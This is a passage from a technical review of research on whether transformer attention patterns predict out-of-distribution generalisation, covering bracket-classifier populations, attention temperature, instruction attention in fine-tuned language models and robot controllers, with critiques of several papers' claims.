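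In the SFT data, one answer to each question is common and the others are rare. A single step of SFT raises the score of each cue roughly in proportion to how often its answer appears. RL rewards all the correct answers equally, so it gives their cues equal scores. On familiar prompts, the SFT model puts nearly all its attention on the cue for the common answer, while the RL model spreads its attention evenly over the cues for all the correct answers. Both models do well on these prompts because any correct answer counts.

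The out-of-distribution prompts contain only one type of cue, repeated among context tokens, so only its answer is correct. Let S be the share of attention on the cue, with the rest on context tokens. The output layer then gives

- K²ˢ to the correct answer,
- 1 to each of the K − 1 other answers to the same question,
- K⁻²ˢ to each of the (L − 1)K answers to other questions,
- K²⁻⁴ˢ to the wrong answer that context tokens point to.

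The probability of the correct answer is its value divided by the total. With K = 100 and L = 5:

| Attention on the cue (S) | Value for the correct answer | Total | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 249 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 204 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 10,000 | 10,099 | 0.99 |

According to the theorem, the SFT model gives the cue nearly all its attention if the answer made up at least 1/log K (about 22% here) of the training examples for that question. If the answer made up at most 1/K (1%), the model gives the cue only half its attention and is right less than half the time. The RL model gives nearly all its attention to whichever cue is present.

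In their proof, Hou and colleagues state that the error for well-covered answers is of order 1/K³, but their formula leaves out the other K − 1 answers to the same question. When those are included, as in the table, the error is about 1/K, which is still small.

The other, more serious problem is that the proof asserts the even split for rare answers without deriving it, and the split fits poorly with an earlier lemma in the same paper. In that lemma, training pushes the scores of context tokens so low that, with K = 100, they would get roughly 0.01% of the attention on these prompts. The cue for a rare answer would then get almost all the attention, and the SFT model would answer correctly too. The formula linking attention to error is sound, but the claim that SFT fails on rare answers needs a better argument.

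Their experiments do support the importance of varied data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse than RL, but SFT on about 138,000 solutions, as many as RL had used, reached 43.7. The larger datasets also covered more of the rarer solution methods. These results do not show that attention caused the improvement.

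### The best attention temperature

A model's robustness can also depend on how sharply it concentrates its attention. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) studies the attention temperature τ, which divides all the scores before the softmax. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. The higher-scoring token still gets more weight, but the attention is more evenly spread.

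Their model also has to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, but the inputs can now be any vectors drawn from a normal distribution. They replace the softmax with an approximation that is easier to analyse, leave out the MLPs and choose parameters that imitate the best possible estimator on the training distribution. The expected error under a shift is then

P/τ² − R/τ + constant,

where P and R depend on the model and the test data. When both are positive, the error is lowest at τ = 2P/R.

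In a simple case, the test inputs have a times the variance of the training inputs, the coefficients of the rule have variance b, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². For inputs with d dimensions and a prompt of length l, the best temperature is approximately

τ = a + (σ²/b + ad)/l.

With a = 2, b = 1, σ² = 0.01, d = 50 and l = 500, the temperature is about 2.2, and it approaches a in very long prompts. Each score is a product of two inputs, so doubling their variance makes the scores about twice as large, and a temperature of 2 returns them to their usual size. Noisy labels also require a higher temperature, especially in short prompts.

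In simulations, the best temperature brought the model back close to the optimal estimator after the input variance changed. Demir and Doğan report that their predictions also held for GPT-2, which has ordinary softmax attention and MLPs, on linear regression.

The formula does not apply directly to question answering in Llama 2, so they derived a rule of thumb from it, based on the ratio between the variance and the mean of the attention scores. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model science questions preceded by examples, some with plausible but wrong answers, and changed the temperature in every layer. A well-chosen temperature improved accuracy, and the best value rose with the proportion of wrong examples, as the theory predicts.

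This is causal evidence that the sharpness of attention affects robustness. But the best temperature depends on the test data, so sharp attention is not by itself a sign of robustness. The same sharpness could suit clean examples and be too high for noisy ones.

### Why these results are compatible

The bracket proof seems to contradict the others because it makes different assumptions about what training can change. Suppose a prompt contains the labels 3 and −1, and the right answer is 3. If a head has to pass on the labels as they are, only attention weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer. If training can also change the values the tokens pass on, for example to 6 and 0, equal weights also give 3.

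Three of the papers study models in which only the attention weights can adapt, so those weights have to do all of the computation. Deng and colleagues fix the value matrix and have no later layers that could make up for poor attention. Hou and colleagues fix the output layer and let the head pass on the tokens' vectors unchanged. Demir and Doğan leave out the MLPs and vary the temperature while holding all the other parameters fixed. When Wen and colleagues let the value vectors and the MLP adapt too, many attention patterns work equally well.

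Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can give the same output even when the value vectors are fixed. Their proof doesn't undermine the result on unfamiliar features, because Deng and colleagues average the error over all possible rules, and weights that happen to give the right answer under one rule will fail under others.

The bracket experiments fit this account. Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with a fixed one that supplied only each bracket's type and depth, which left the models fewer ways to solve the task. The average difference between attention patterns from separate training runs then fell from more than 2.2 to 0.24.

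Fine-tuned language models are usually closer to the unrestricted bracket models, because fine-tuning can change their value vectors and MLPs. Their greater size makes the problem worse, since extra layers add more possible solutions. But if a developer updated only the query and key matrices in several copies of one pretrained model, any difference in behaviour between the copies would have to come from their attention weights, so their attention patterns would be much better candidates for a diagnostic. Even then, measurements on familiar data might not be enough, because a model can have nearly perfect attention on that data and uniform attention on new features.

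## Attention patterns compared across 270 trained models

Proofs can show which attention patterns are compatible with a behaviour, but not how often training produces each one. To test whether attention predicts generalisation in practice, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, and a smaller set of models on a second task. They recorded the models' attention on familiar data, then tested the models on unfamiliar data. Their experiments are the closest test of the claim that attention has predictive validity.

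### Two rules that fit the same training data

The models label strings of round brackets as true or false. In the true training strings, the brackets are properly nested, so there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. In the false training strings, the two numbers differ, so the brackets cannot be properly nested. A model can therefore label every training string correctly with either of two rules. The equal-count rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to come after its partner.

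A reader can apply the rules by hand by going through the string from left to right and keeping a running depth, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket. The equal-count rule requires only that the final depth is 0, and the nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below 0.

| String | Depth after each bracket | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
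|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | Training |
| (()( | 1, 2, 1, 2 | false | false | Training |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | OOD test only |
| )()( | −1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | OOD test only |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains only strings like the last two, on which the rules disagree. Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a model labels false. A model that follows the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0%.

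Twelve one-layer models followed a third rule on the OOD strings, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. They scored about 55% because that share of the test strings begins with a closing bracket. This rule would fail on the training data, so these models must have relied on something else there.

### The 270 models

Each model was trained for five passes over 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. The models had one, two or three layers, one of two widths, and one of three levels of weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, using five random initialisations and three orderings of the data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data.

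The models' OOD accuracy nevertheless ranged from 0% to 100%. Of the 66 models that scored exactly 0%, 61 had one layer. Two-layer models clustered around 90%, while three-layer models were spread widely. Only 28 models scored 90% or more, and only three followed the nesting rule on every test string.

OOD accuracy depended heavily on chance. Changing only the initialisation or only the order of the training data often moved it by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li et al.), a companion paper on the same models, reports that LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, consistently learned the nesting rule. Chance affects transformers more, so a developer who knew only a model's design and ID accuracy could easily misjudge its behaviour on the OOD strings.

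### Heads that track depth

A model that follows the nesting rule has to detect when the depth falls below zero. Li and colleagues therefore looked for depth-tracking heads, whose attention depends on whether a bracket is at negative depth. They found two types:

- A negative-depth detector favours brackets at negative depth, which are the ones that violate the nesting rule.
- A sign-matching head favours brackets whose depth has the same sign as the final depth, with zero counted as non-negative.

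A head qualifies if it behaves this way on at least 80% of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths.

The training string "())(((" has depths 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A negative-depth detector favours the third bracket, while a sign-matching head favours the other five. The string "()))(" has depths 1, 0, −1, −2 and −1, and both types favour the last three brackets. On ID data, the two types therefore differ only on strings with a positive final depth. On OOD data, the final depth is always 0, so a sign-matching head favours the brackets that do not violate the nesting rule.

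No model had a depth-tracking head in its first layer, which makes sense because a head can select brackets by depth only if an earlier layer has computed the depth. One-layer models therefore had no such heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

Among the deeper models, those with at least one depth-tracking head on ID data were more likely to follow the nesting rule on OOD data. This held for two-layer and three-layer models separately. It also held among models with the same depth and weight decay, when those settings produced mixed behaviour. In these groups, the median model without a depth-tracking head did no better on OOD data than the bottom quarter of models with one. The attention patterns therefore provided information about OOD behaviour beyond the training settings.

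### Forecasts for held-out models

Li and colleagues then tested whether attention could predict the behaviour of held-out models. They fitted predictors on 150 models and tested them on the other 120, repeating this with 50 random splits. One predictor used only the presence of a depth-tracking head on ID data. Another combined five general attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and how much weight falls on the last tenth of the string. A third used only each model's depth, width and weight decay.

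The study scored each predictor by its AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen model that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A harder test held out all 30 models with a particular depth and weight decay, to measure how well the predictor worked on a new training recipe.

| Predictor | AUROC, random split | AUROC, unfamiliar recipe |
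|---|---|---|
| Depth-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the recipe was familiar, the training settings gave better forecasts than attention did. A developer who has already trained and tested several models the same way should therefore start with how those models behaved. Attention was more useful for an unfamiliar recipe, where the training settings were little better than guessing. But an AUROC of about 0.75 means ranking one pair in four wrongly, which is too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model. The estimate also covers only six recipes, because the other three did not produce both kinds of model.

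The five general statistics, which do not involve brackets or depth, forecast slightly better than the depth-tracking heads. Since this forecast did not require understanding the attention patterns, it weakens the argument that prediction depends on interpreting them. The result is encouraging for practical use, though, because nobody knows in advance which type of head to look for in a large language model.

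Models with a depth-tracking head almost always followed the nesting rule, but some models followed it without one. This is possible because uniform attention can also solve bracket tasks, as Wen and colleagues proved. Finding a depth-tracking head is therefore good evidence that a model follows the rule, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A developer who wants to catch brittle models before release would prefer a test that is more reliable at identifying models that fail than at confirming those that succeed.

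### Flattening the attention

To test whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or flattening part of a model to see what changes. They made every head in every model attend evenly to all preceding tokens and changed nothing else.

The ablation reduced in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, but it changed out-of-distribution accuracy a great deal in many models. Across models, the correlation between its effects on in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was only 0.24. A developer who ran this ablation on familiar data would conclude that attention hardly mattered, which would often be wrong for unfamiliar data.

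Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation on ID data but are unreliable on OOD data. There may be a simpler explanation. A model can classify the ID strings just by counting brackets, which requires only uniform attention. The OOD strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model has to use the order of the brackets to reject them.

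Flattening attention tended to lower OOD accuracy in models with negative-depth detectors and raise it in models with sign-matching heads. Both types of head were about equally common signs of the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads seemed to counteract it.

The definition of a sign-matching head suggests why. Suppose an OOD string of 20 brackets has two at negative depth, which are the evidence that the string should be rejected. Uniform attention gives those two a combined 10% of the weight. A sign-matching head puts more weight on the other 18 and might give the two only 2%. Flattening the attention would then increase their weight fivefold.

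It is less clear why models that follow the nesting rule would develop heads that interfere with it. Li and colleagues propose that the heads are side effects of learning the rule, or that they work properly on ID data but malfunction on OOD data. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* compares such side effects to junk DNA, which makes up much of the genetic code without influencing the organism. Li and colleagues reject the possibility that the heads are left over from an early stage of training, because sign-matching heads are more common in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove parts that a model no longer uses.

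### How far the ablation supports the argument

Li and colleagues flattened every head at once to treat all the models equally, since some have no depth-tracking heads and others have several. This removes much more than the depth-tracking heads, so other heads could be responsible for the change. They also tried flattening one head at a time, and replacing each head's attention with its average pattern on the test set. The effects kept the same directions, although they were smaller for single heads. For the single-head test, they plotted only the head with the largest effect in each model, which exaggerates the typical size of the effect but does not explain why the two types differ in direction.

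A more serious problem is that the forecasts and the ablation results rely on different ways of sorting the heads. The forecasts are based on each head's behaviour on ID data, the only data a developer would have before release. The finding that sign-matching heads suppress the nesting rule depends on sorting heads by their behaviour on OOD data. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their ID behaviour instead, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy, as one would expect if the heads were helping.

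The two ways of sorting heads disagree because some heads attend differently on OOD data. On that data, 25% of the ID sign-matching heads consistently favoured brackets at negative depth, while no ID negative-depth detector became sign-matching. The finding that a pattern can predict a rule while suppressing it therefore applies to heads that a developer could identify only with OOD data.

### Turning statements into questions

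The second task gives better evidence that attention can predict a behaviour without causing it. The model must turn an English statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. For example, "The cat does chase the birds that do sing" should become "Does the cat chase the birds that do sing?"

In every training sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a model could learn to form questions by moving the first auxiliary or by moving the main one. The two rules give different results on the out-of-distribution (OOD) sentences. For "The cat that doesn't sleep does sing", moving the main auxiliary gives "Does the cat that doesn't sleep sing?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't the cat that sleep does sing?"

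Li and colleagues trained 79 six-layer models of about 19 million parameters, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. All had perfect ID accuracy. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention just before the model wrote the question, on at least 80% of ID sentences. These 59 models were more likely than the others to move the main auxiliary on OOD sentences, and the presence of such a head predicted the behaviour of held-out models with an AUROC of 0.76. Training settings could not explain this, because every model had the same ones. The difference between models with and without such a head remained when Li and colleagues varied both thresholds widely.

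These heads are called main-auxiliary-detecting heads, but the measurement doesn't show that they detect the main auxiliary. The main auxiliary always comes first in ID sentences, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would also qualify. This may be why some models with such a head moved the wrong auxiliary on OOD sentences. The attention pattern is still a useful statistical sign of the main-auxiliary rule, even though it also fits the first-auxiliary rule.

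Ablating these heads barely changed accuracy. Replacing their attention with uniform attention lowered OOD accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, and replacing it with the average attention pattern raised OOD accuracy by 0.2. Neither change was clearly different from zero, and all 59 models kept perfect ID accuracy. The heads' attention pattern on ID data therefore predicted OOD behaviour but was not necessary for it. Other heads might have compensated for the ablation, so the result does not prove that these heads contribute nothing in the intact model.

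### Prediction without causal explanation

Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalism treats a theory as a tool for predicting observations, which can succeed without correctly describing their hidden causes. On this view, calling a model "hierarchical" is justified if this helps predict the model's behaviour, even when ablation does not identify a head that carries out the hierarchical rule. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper on the bracket task, had already challenged the view that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

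Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) defend a similar approach in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* by analogy with medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease long before anyone understood the biology of fats in the body.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposing view, though it still treats forecasting future failures as the strongest test of an interpretation. It argues that the forecast should come from a hypothesis about the mechanism that specifies what would happen if conditions changed. A correlation alone gives no reason to expect that it will hold under a new training recipe, and in the bracket experiment the depth-tracking heads did become less reliable, with their AUROC falling from 0.85 to 0.73.

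In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used language models' internal features to predict whether the models would answer correctly on tasks that included recalling facts and following instructions. Features with a causal role in the behaviour gave better out-of-distribution predictions than features chosen without regard to their causal role.

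These results are compatible with the bracket results because Huang and colleagues predict whether individual answers are correct, while Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model follows. A forecast can work without a causal explanation, as instrumentalists argue, but a developer who can choose between a causal feature and a merely correlated one is safer using the causal one on unfamiliar data.

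### Attention and circuits in other groups of models

*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a related pattern in 52 transformers, each trained on a different table and each with one attention head per block. Each model predicts the label of a new row after reading other labelled rows. The researchers ran all 52 on two unfamiliar tables and measured how similar the attention patterns were in each pair of models. Pairs that performed better on held-out data tended to have more similar attention patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.537.

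This looks different from the bracket models of Wen and colleagues, where equally good models had attention patterns almost as different as random ones. The tabular task probably leaves less room for attention patterns to vary, because a model can do fairly well just by attending to rows similar to the new one and using their labels. The 0.537 is also less precise than its 2,652 data points suggest, since they all come from the same 52 models. The researchers measured attention on the unfamiliar tables, so the result does not show that attention on training data would have given a forecast.

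Other researchers compare circuits, the parts of a network that jointly produce a behaviour. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 image classifiers. They measured whether each model used similar circuits for the same kind of object across picture styles, and distinct circuits for different objects. On one benchmark, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on familiar validation data. This figure needs some caution because the main text describes measuring OOD accuracy on held-out picture styles, but a footnote gives a public benchmark repository as the source of the accuracies.

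In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) also used circuits to choose between vision transformers before release and to monitor them afterwards. Their two measures tracked generalisation better than existing ones, by an average of 13.4% and 34.1%, but require unlabelled examples of the new data. Both groups look for circuits that causally drive a model's predictions, so their success supports looking inside models for signs of generalisation but is not evidence that attention maps alone are enough.

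### The need for a reference population

An attention measurement from one model is hard to interpret alone. If a head gives the instruction 12% of its attention, researchers can't use that figure to predict generalisation until they know how models with 5%, 12% and 20% behaved on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues used 150 models with known out-of-distribution behaviour to predict the behaviour of the other 120.

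To build a reference population, a developer has to test its models on OOD data. The developer can then test the new model directly on the same data, which would be more reliable than any forecast from attention. A forecast saves work only when the OOD test is expensive, as with robot trials or long human evaluations, or when a relationship found under one distribution shift also holds under another. Li and colleagues did not test whether relationships hold across shifts, since each of their tasks had only one kind of shift.

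The number of models also affects how precise the result is. Suppose the firm with forty email sorters finds that instruction attention separates the 20 robust copies from the 20 brittle ones with an AUROC of 0.75. By a standard approximation, the 95% margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so the true value could be anywhere from a modest 0.60 to a strong 0.90. With 270 copies, half of each kind, the margin shrinks to about 0.06.

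Training 270 bracket classifiers takes little compute. If one fine-tuning run of a large language model took eight hours on one machine, 270 runs would take that machine 90 days, not counting OOD testing. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory and storage each run needs, but the developer still has to run the full model on every training example.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, show what is currently feasible. They took three language models with between 9 and 120 billion parameters and tried to strengthen one of 24 traits at a time, such as sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, then measured the side effects on the other traits. Of the 240 runs, 144 involved fine-tuning and the rest only changed the prompt. Each supervised fine-tuning run used just 50 examples, but there were still too many runs to repeat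 each with more than one random seed. The study therefore could not measure the chance variation that was large among the bracket models.

Running the same supervised fine-tuning on the other models gave the best forecast of its side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5, forecasting from a description of the experiment, reached about 0.35. The forecast from other models used only their behaviour. An attention measure would have to improve on that baseline to justify the extra effort, just as the training settings were the baseline for the bracket measures.

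It might be possible to find a warning sign in small models and then apply it to large ones. Chou and colleagues tried this kind of transfer with image classifiers. They trained many medium-sized networks and found that OOD performance was worse when a network represented each class of familiar images in fewer effective dimensions. They then examined 20 public architectures, each released with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher ID accuracy, but where the older weights represented classes in more effective dimensions, they did better on OOD data. The public models had been trained with a variety of recipes, so the sign carried over to models quite unlike the ones the researchers had trained. We can't assume that a sign based on attention patterns would also carry over, because attention patterns depend much more on the task and the prompt.

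### From bracket models to fine-tuned language models

Li and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, and their tasks made prediction unusually easy. They knew both candidate rules in advance and could build a test set on which the rules always disagreed. A fine-tuned language model may follow a mixture of rules that nobody has listed, and different rules for different prompts. The bracket task also has no instruction, so the results do not show that attention to instructions predicts generalisation well.

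The bracket and question models also learned their tasks from scratch, whereas fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model start with identical heads. This could make forecasting easier, because a given head probably does a similar job in every copy and researchers can compare it directly. But a short fine-tuning run may change attention so little that random variation hides the difference between robust and brittle copies, which would make forecasting harder. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, which would favour measures that combine many heads, such as their five general statistics.

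Evidence from large models gives some reason to doubt internal measurements more generally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested explanations for them by editing the prompts. AI agents with tools for reading the models' internal activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study did not compare attention across a population of models, so it does not contradict the bracket results. But it suggests that any attention-based forecast for a large model should also have to beat predictions made from the model's ordinary outputs.

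## Attention to instructions in fine-tuned language and robot models

Unlike the bracket models, some models take instructions. Researchers have measured attention in several of these, but few of the studies also test the model on data unlike its training data. The most informative results come from robot models.

### Models that ignore a changed prompt

Lin and colleagues demonstrated a clear case of the failure that an attention diagnostic would have to detect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each paired with a correct move. The training prompt always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". Both models solved more than 90% of the test puzzles with that prompt, but none when the prompt renamed the moves as letters, numbers or arbitrary symbols.

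A model could fail these tests because the unfamiliar prompt disrupted its puzzle solving, or because it solved the puzzle but answered with the old names. To find out which, Lin and colleagues built "fake environments", in which the prompt specifies the new names but the scoring accepts only the old ones. A model that follows the prompt scores 0. Qwen scored 0.93 and Llama 0.90, so both could still solve the puzzles but were answering with the old names they had learned in training.

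Lin and colleagues fixed the failure by varying the prompts. In each training example, they replaced the names of the four moves with randomly chosen words and stated in the prompt which move each word meant. The table gives success rates on Sokoban.

| Model and training prompts | Familiar prompt | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one prompt | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
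| Qwen, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Llama, one prompt | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |

Llama behaved the same way in the card game. After training on one prompt, in which the jack, queen and king counted as 10, it never succeeded when the prompt said they counted as 5, but it succeeded 68% of the time in the fake environment. Training on varied prompts raised its success rate under the new rule to 64%. Qwen, by contrast, succeeded 23% of the time under the new rule and only 1% of the time in the fake environment, so most of its failures were not caused by using the old values.

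Varied prompts did not help with every shift. When the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, which were larger than any number in the training data, Qwen's success rose only from 0.06 to 0.07. Training on worked reasoning raised it to 0.86, even with a single prompt.

Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models' answers followed the new instructions as training went on. Both models usually did so at first, but fine-tuning on one prompt quickly removed this ability on Sokoban. Penalising changes to the model's weights preserved some of it. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the Sokoban puzzles with renamed moves, although its success with the familiar prompt fell to 77%.

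### Why attention might not reveal this failure

Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts work by enforcing the model's attention to the instructions. This is plausible, but they did not measure attention, and none of their experiments tests the claim.

Attention weights on the training prompt might well have looked normal. In the Sokoban prompt, the names of the moves come before the puzzle position. Tokens in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so if the prompt never changes, the vectors at those names are identical in every layer for every puzzle. A head that gives the names 30% of its weight therefore adds much the same vector each time, and later layers can treat it as a constant. Training on one prompt thus gives the model little reason to stop attending to the names, even though it has no reason to use them.

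High attention to the instruction on familiar prompts would then be consistent with both a model that follows the instruction and one that has memorised it. Even on a renamed prompt, a memorising model could attend to the new names while its later layers still produced "up" and "down". Low attention to the names would be more informative, though an earlier layer might already have copied them to other token positions.

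### Constraint attention when a model reasons first

Worked reasoning also helped in the Sokoban experiments, where it raised Qwen's success with numbered moves from 0 to 0.80 when training used a single prompt. But when a user asks a general-purpose model to reason before answering, the model often follows instructions less well. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this for 13 of 14 models on a test with easily checked constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

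They looked for an explanation in attention. For each prompt, they used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that state a constraint, and called this set C. At step t of the answer, constraint attention in layer l is

α(l, t) = (1 / |C|) Σ aⱼ(l, t), summed over every token j in C,

where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, averaged over the layer's heads. Li, Yu and colleagues averaged α over the whole answer and subtracted the value with reasoning from the value without it.

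Li, Yu and colleagues measured constraint attention in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It was usually lower after reasoning. On average, it dropped further on prompts where reasoning made the answer worse than on prompts where reasoning made it better, particularly in the early and middle layers. The researchers conclude that low constraint attention predicts these failures, but they report only average differences and no test of how well the measure predicts failure on a new prompt.

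The overall drop is hard to interpret because reasoning lengthens the context, which lowers raw attention shares even if the heads treat the constraint no differently. The formula does not correct for context length.

The comparison between helpful and harmful reasoning is stronger, since both groups of answers follow reasoning. Li, Yu and colleagues also found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and its effect on performance. But the length of the answer could still affect the comparison. In many of the failures they describe, the answer exceeded a word limit or added an unrequested explanation. Later tokens in a longer answer have more context to attend to, which lowers average constraint attention. In those cases the failure would have lowered the attention, rather than the reverse.

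Reasoning can also create a second copy of the constraint. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a cover letter with an exact phrase and nothing after it. It added a full stop when it answered without reasoning, but complied when it first wrote out that nothing could follow the phrase. A model that does this can read the constraint from its own reasoning, which is not part of C, so attention to the original wording could fall even while the constraint had more influence.

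These measurements compare two prompts given to the same model, so they concern generalisation after fine-tuning only indirectly. The paper also compares released models with and without reasoning training, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 85.2% and 83.3% on the same test, but it gives no attention figures for them. Li, Yu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each model to predict whether reasoning would help on a given instruction. The classifiers had no access to the model's attention, and their validation accuracy was typically between 75% and 92%. Constraint attention would be worth measuring only if it improved on these predictions.

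### Earlier instructions in a conversation

An instruction may also come several turns before the answer it applies to. Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, tested models on about 1,100 conversations in which a later request depends on earlier ones. For example, a user might ask the model to keep a medical condition secret and later ask for an email that would naturally mention the condition.

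Forgetting does not seem to explain the failures. When Han asked GPT-4o to repeat an earlier instruction, it averaged 0.821 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, and 61% of its answers were perfect. Yet on five of the nine tasks, it performed worse as the conversation grew longer.

Han then plotted attention for two failures by a different model, Llama-3.2-Instruct. In one, the model revealed private information, and little of its attention was on the instruction to keep it secret. In the other, it failed to keep track of changing product details over several turns, and most of its attention was on the latest turn. Han suggests the models fail because they do not attend enough to earlier instructions.

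Two heat maps of failures cannot establish this. The latest turn contains the request that the model is answering, so it would probably get a lot of attention in successful answers too, and Han shows no heat maps of successes for comparison. Concentrating on the latest turn is also often harmless. On MT-Bench, a popular test with two-turn conversations, GPT-3.5 scored 7.81 out of 10 on the second turn when given the whole conversation and 7.80 when given only the latest request. Low attention to an earlier instruction can be a warning sign only if the answer depends on that instruction.

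The recall results show that a model whose attention to an instruction is low while it writes an answer has not necessarily lost the instruction. It can usually retrieve the instruction if the user asks for it directly.

### Attention before and after fine-tuning

Unlike these two studies, *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models* (Jeon and Strube, 2025) compares models' attention before and after fine-tuning. Jeon and Strube trained low-rank adapters for five models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. Accuracy rose in every model, for example from 0.38 to 0.60 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.26 to 0.52 in Llama 3.2 1B.

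They measure attention between entities, which they define as noun phrases. They average the heads in the last layer and calculate what share of the attention between different tokens passes between two entity tokens. They report that this share rose in all five models and attribute the better accuracy to the rise.

The paper's table contradicts this, showing the share falling in four of the five models, by 0.49 to 0.94 percentage points, and rising by 0.04 points in the fifth. The model with the largest gain in accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B, had the largest fall. Jeon and Strube divide attention into three types that together cover every pair of tokens, so the changes in the three shares should add up to zero, but for Llama 3.2 1B they add up to 2.8 points. The study therefore cannot support a claim that fine-tuning raises or lowers attention to entities.

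A consistent rise in attention would also have been weak evidence about generalisation. Jeon and Strube tested accuracy on reviews from the same dataset as the training examples. Training changed both accuracy and attention, so they would have been correlated whether or not one caused the other. They also attached the adapters only to the attention matrices. With adapters on the MLPs, the same models might have reached the same accuracy with a different change in attention.

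Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Rapid Generalization of SFT*, used a gradient-based method to study which attention heads become active during supervised fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning activates particular heads for particular tasks, and that the pattern for a complex task combines the patterns for simpler ones. After training on a small number of examples, changes to a few parameters could alter these patterns substantially. They then used these findings to make fine-tuning more efficient and effective.

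Head activation in this sense identifies the heads that matter for a task, whereas instruction attention measures how much the heads attend to certain words. If fine-tuning mainly changes a few task-specific heads, an average over all the heads in a model will barely show the change. Zhao and colleagues therefore give a reason to choose the heads before measuring their attention.

### Robots that repeat their old task

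*Beyond Linear Decodability* offers the strongest test so far because it measures attention, internal representations and behaviour in the same models. It studies world action models, which are robot controllers built on video generators. These models predict how the scene in front of the robot will change and which movements will cause that change.

These models fail in much the same way as the Sokoban models. One benchmark gives a robot a new instruction in a familiar scene, then scores both the new task and the one the robot learned in that scene. The OpenWAM model completed the new task in 5.1% of attempts and the old one in 80.9%. Scoring the old task serves the same purpose as the fake environments in Sokoban, because it shows that the robot is still competent but has ignored the instruction.

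One of the two ways the researchers improved OpenWAM was to fine-tune it on pairs of demonstrations that start from an identical scene but have different instructions, such as lifting the white shoe or the brown shoe. The model therefore has to use the instruction, not just the camera image, to predict the right movement. On scenes held out from training, success rose from 11.05% to 47.76%.

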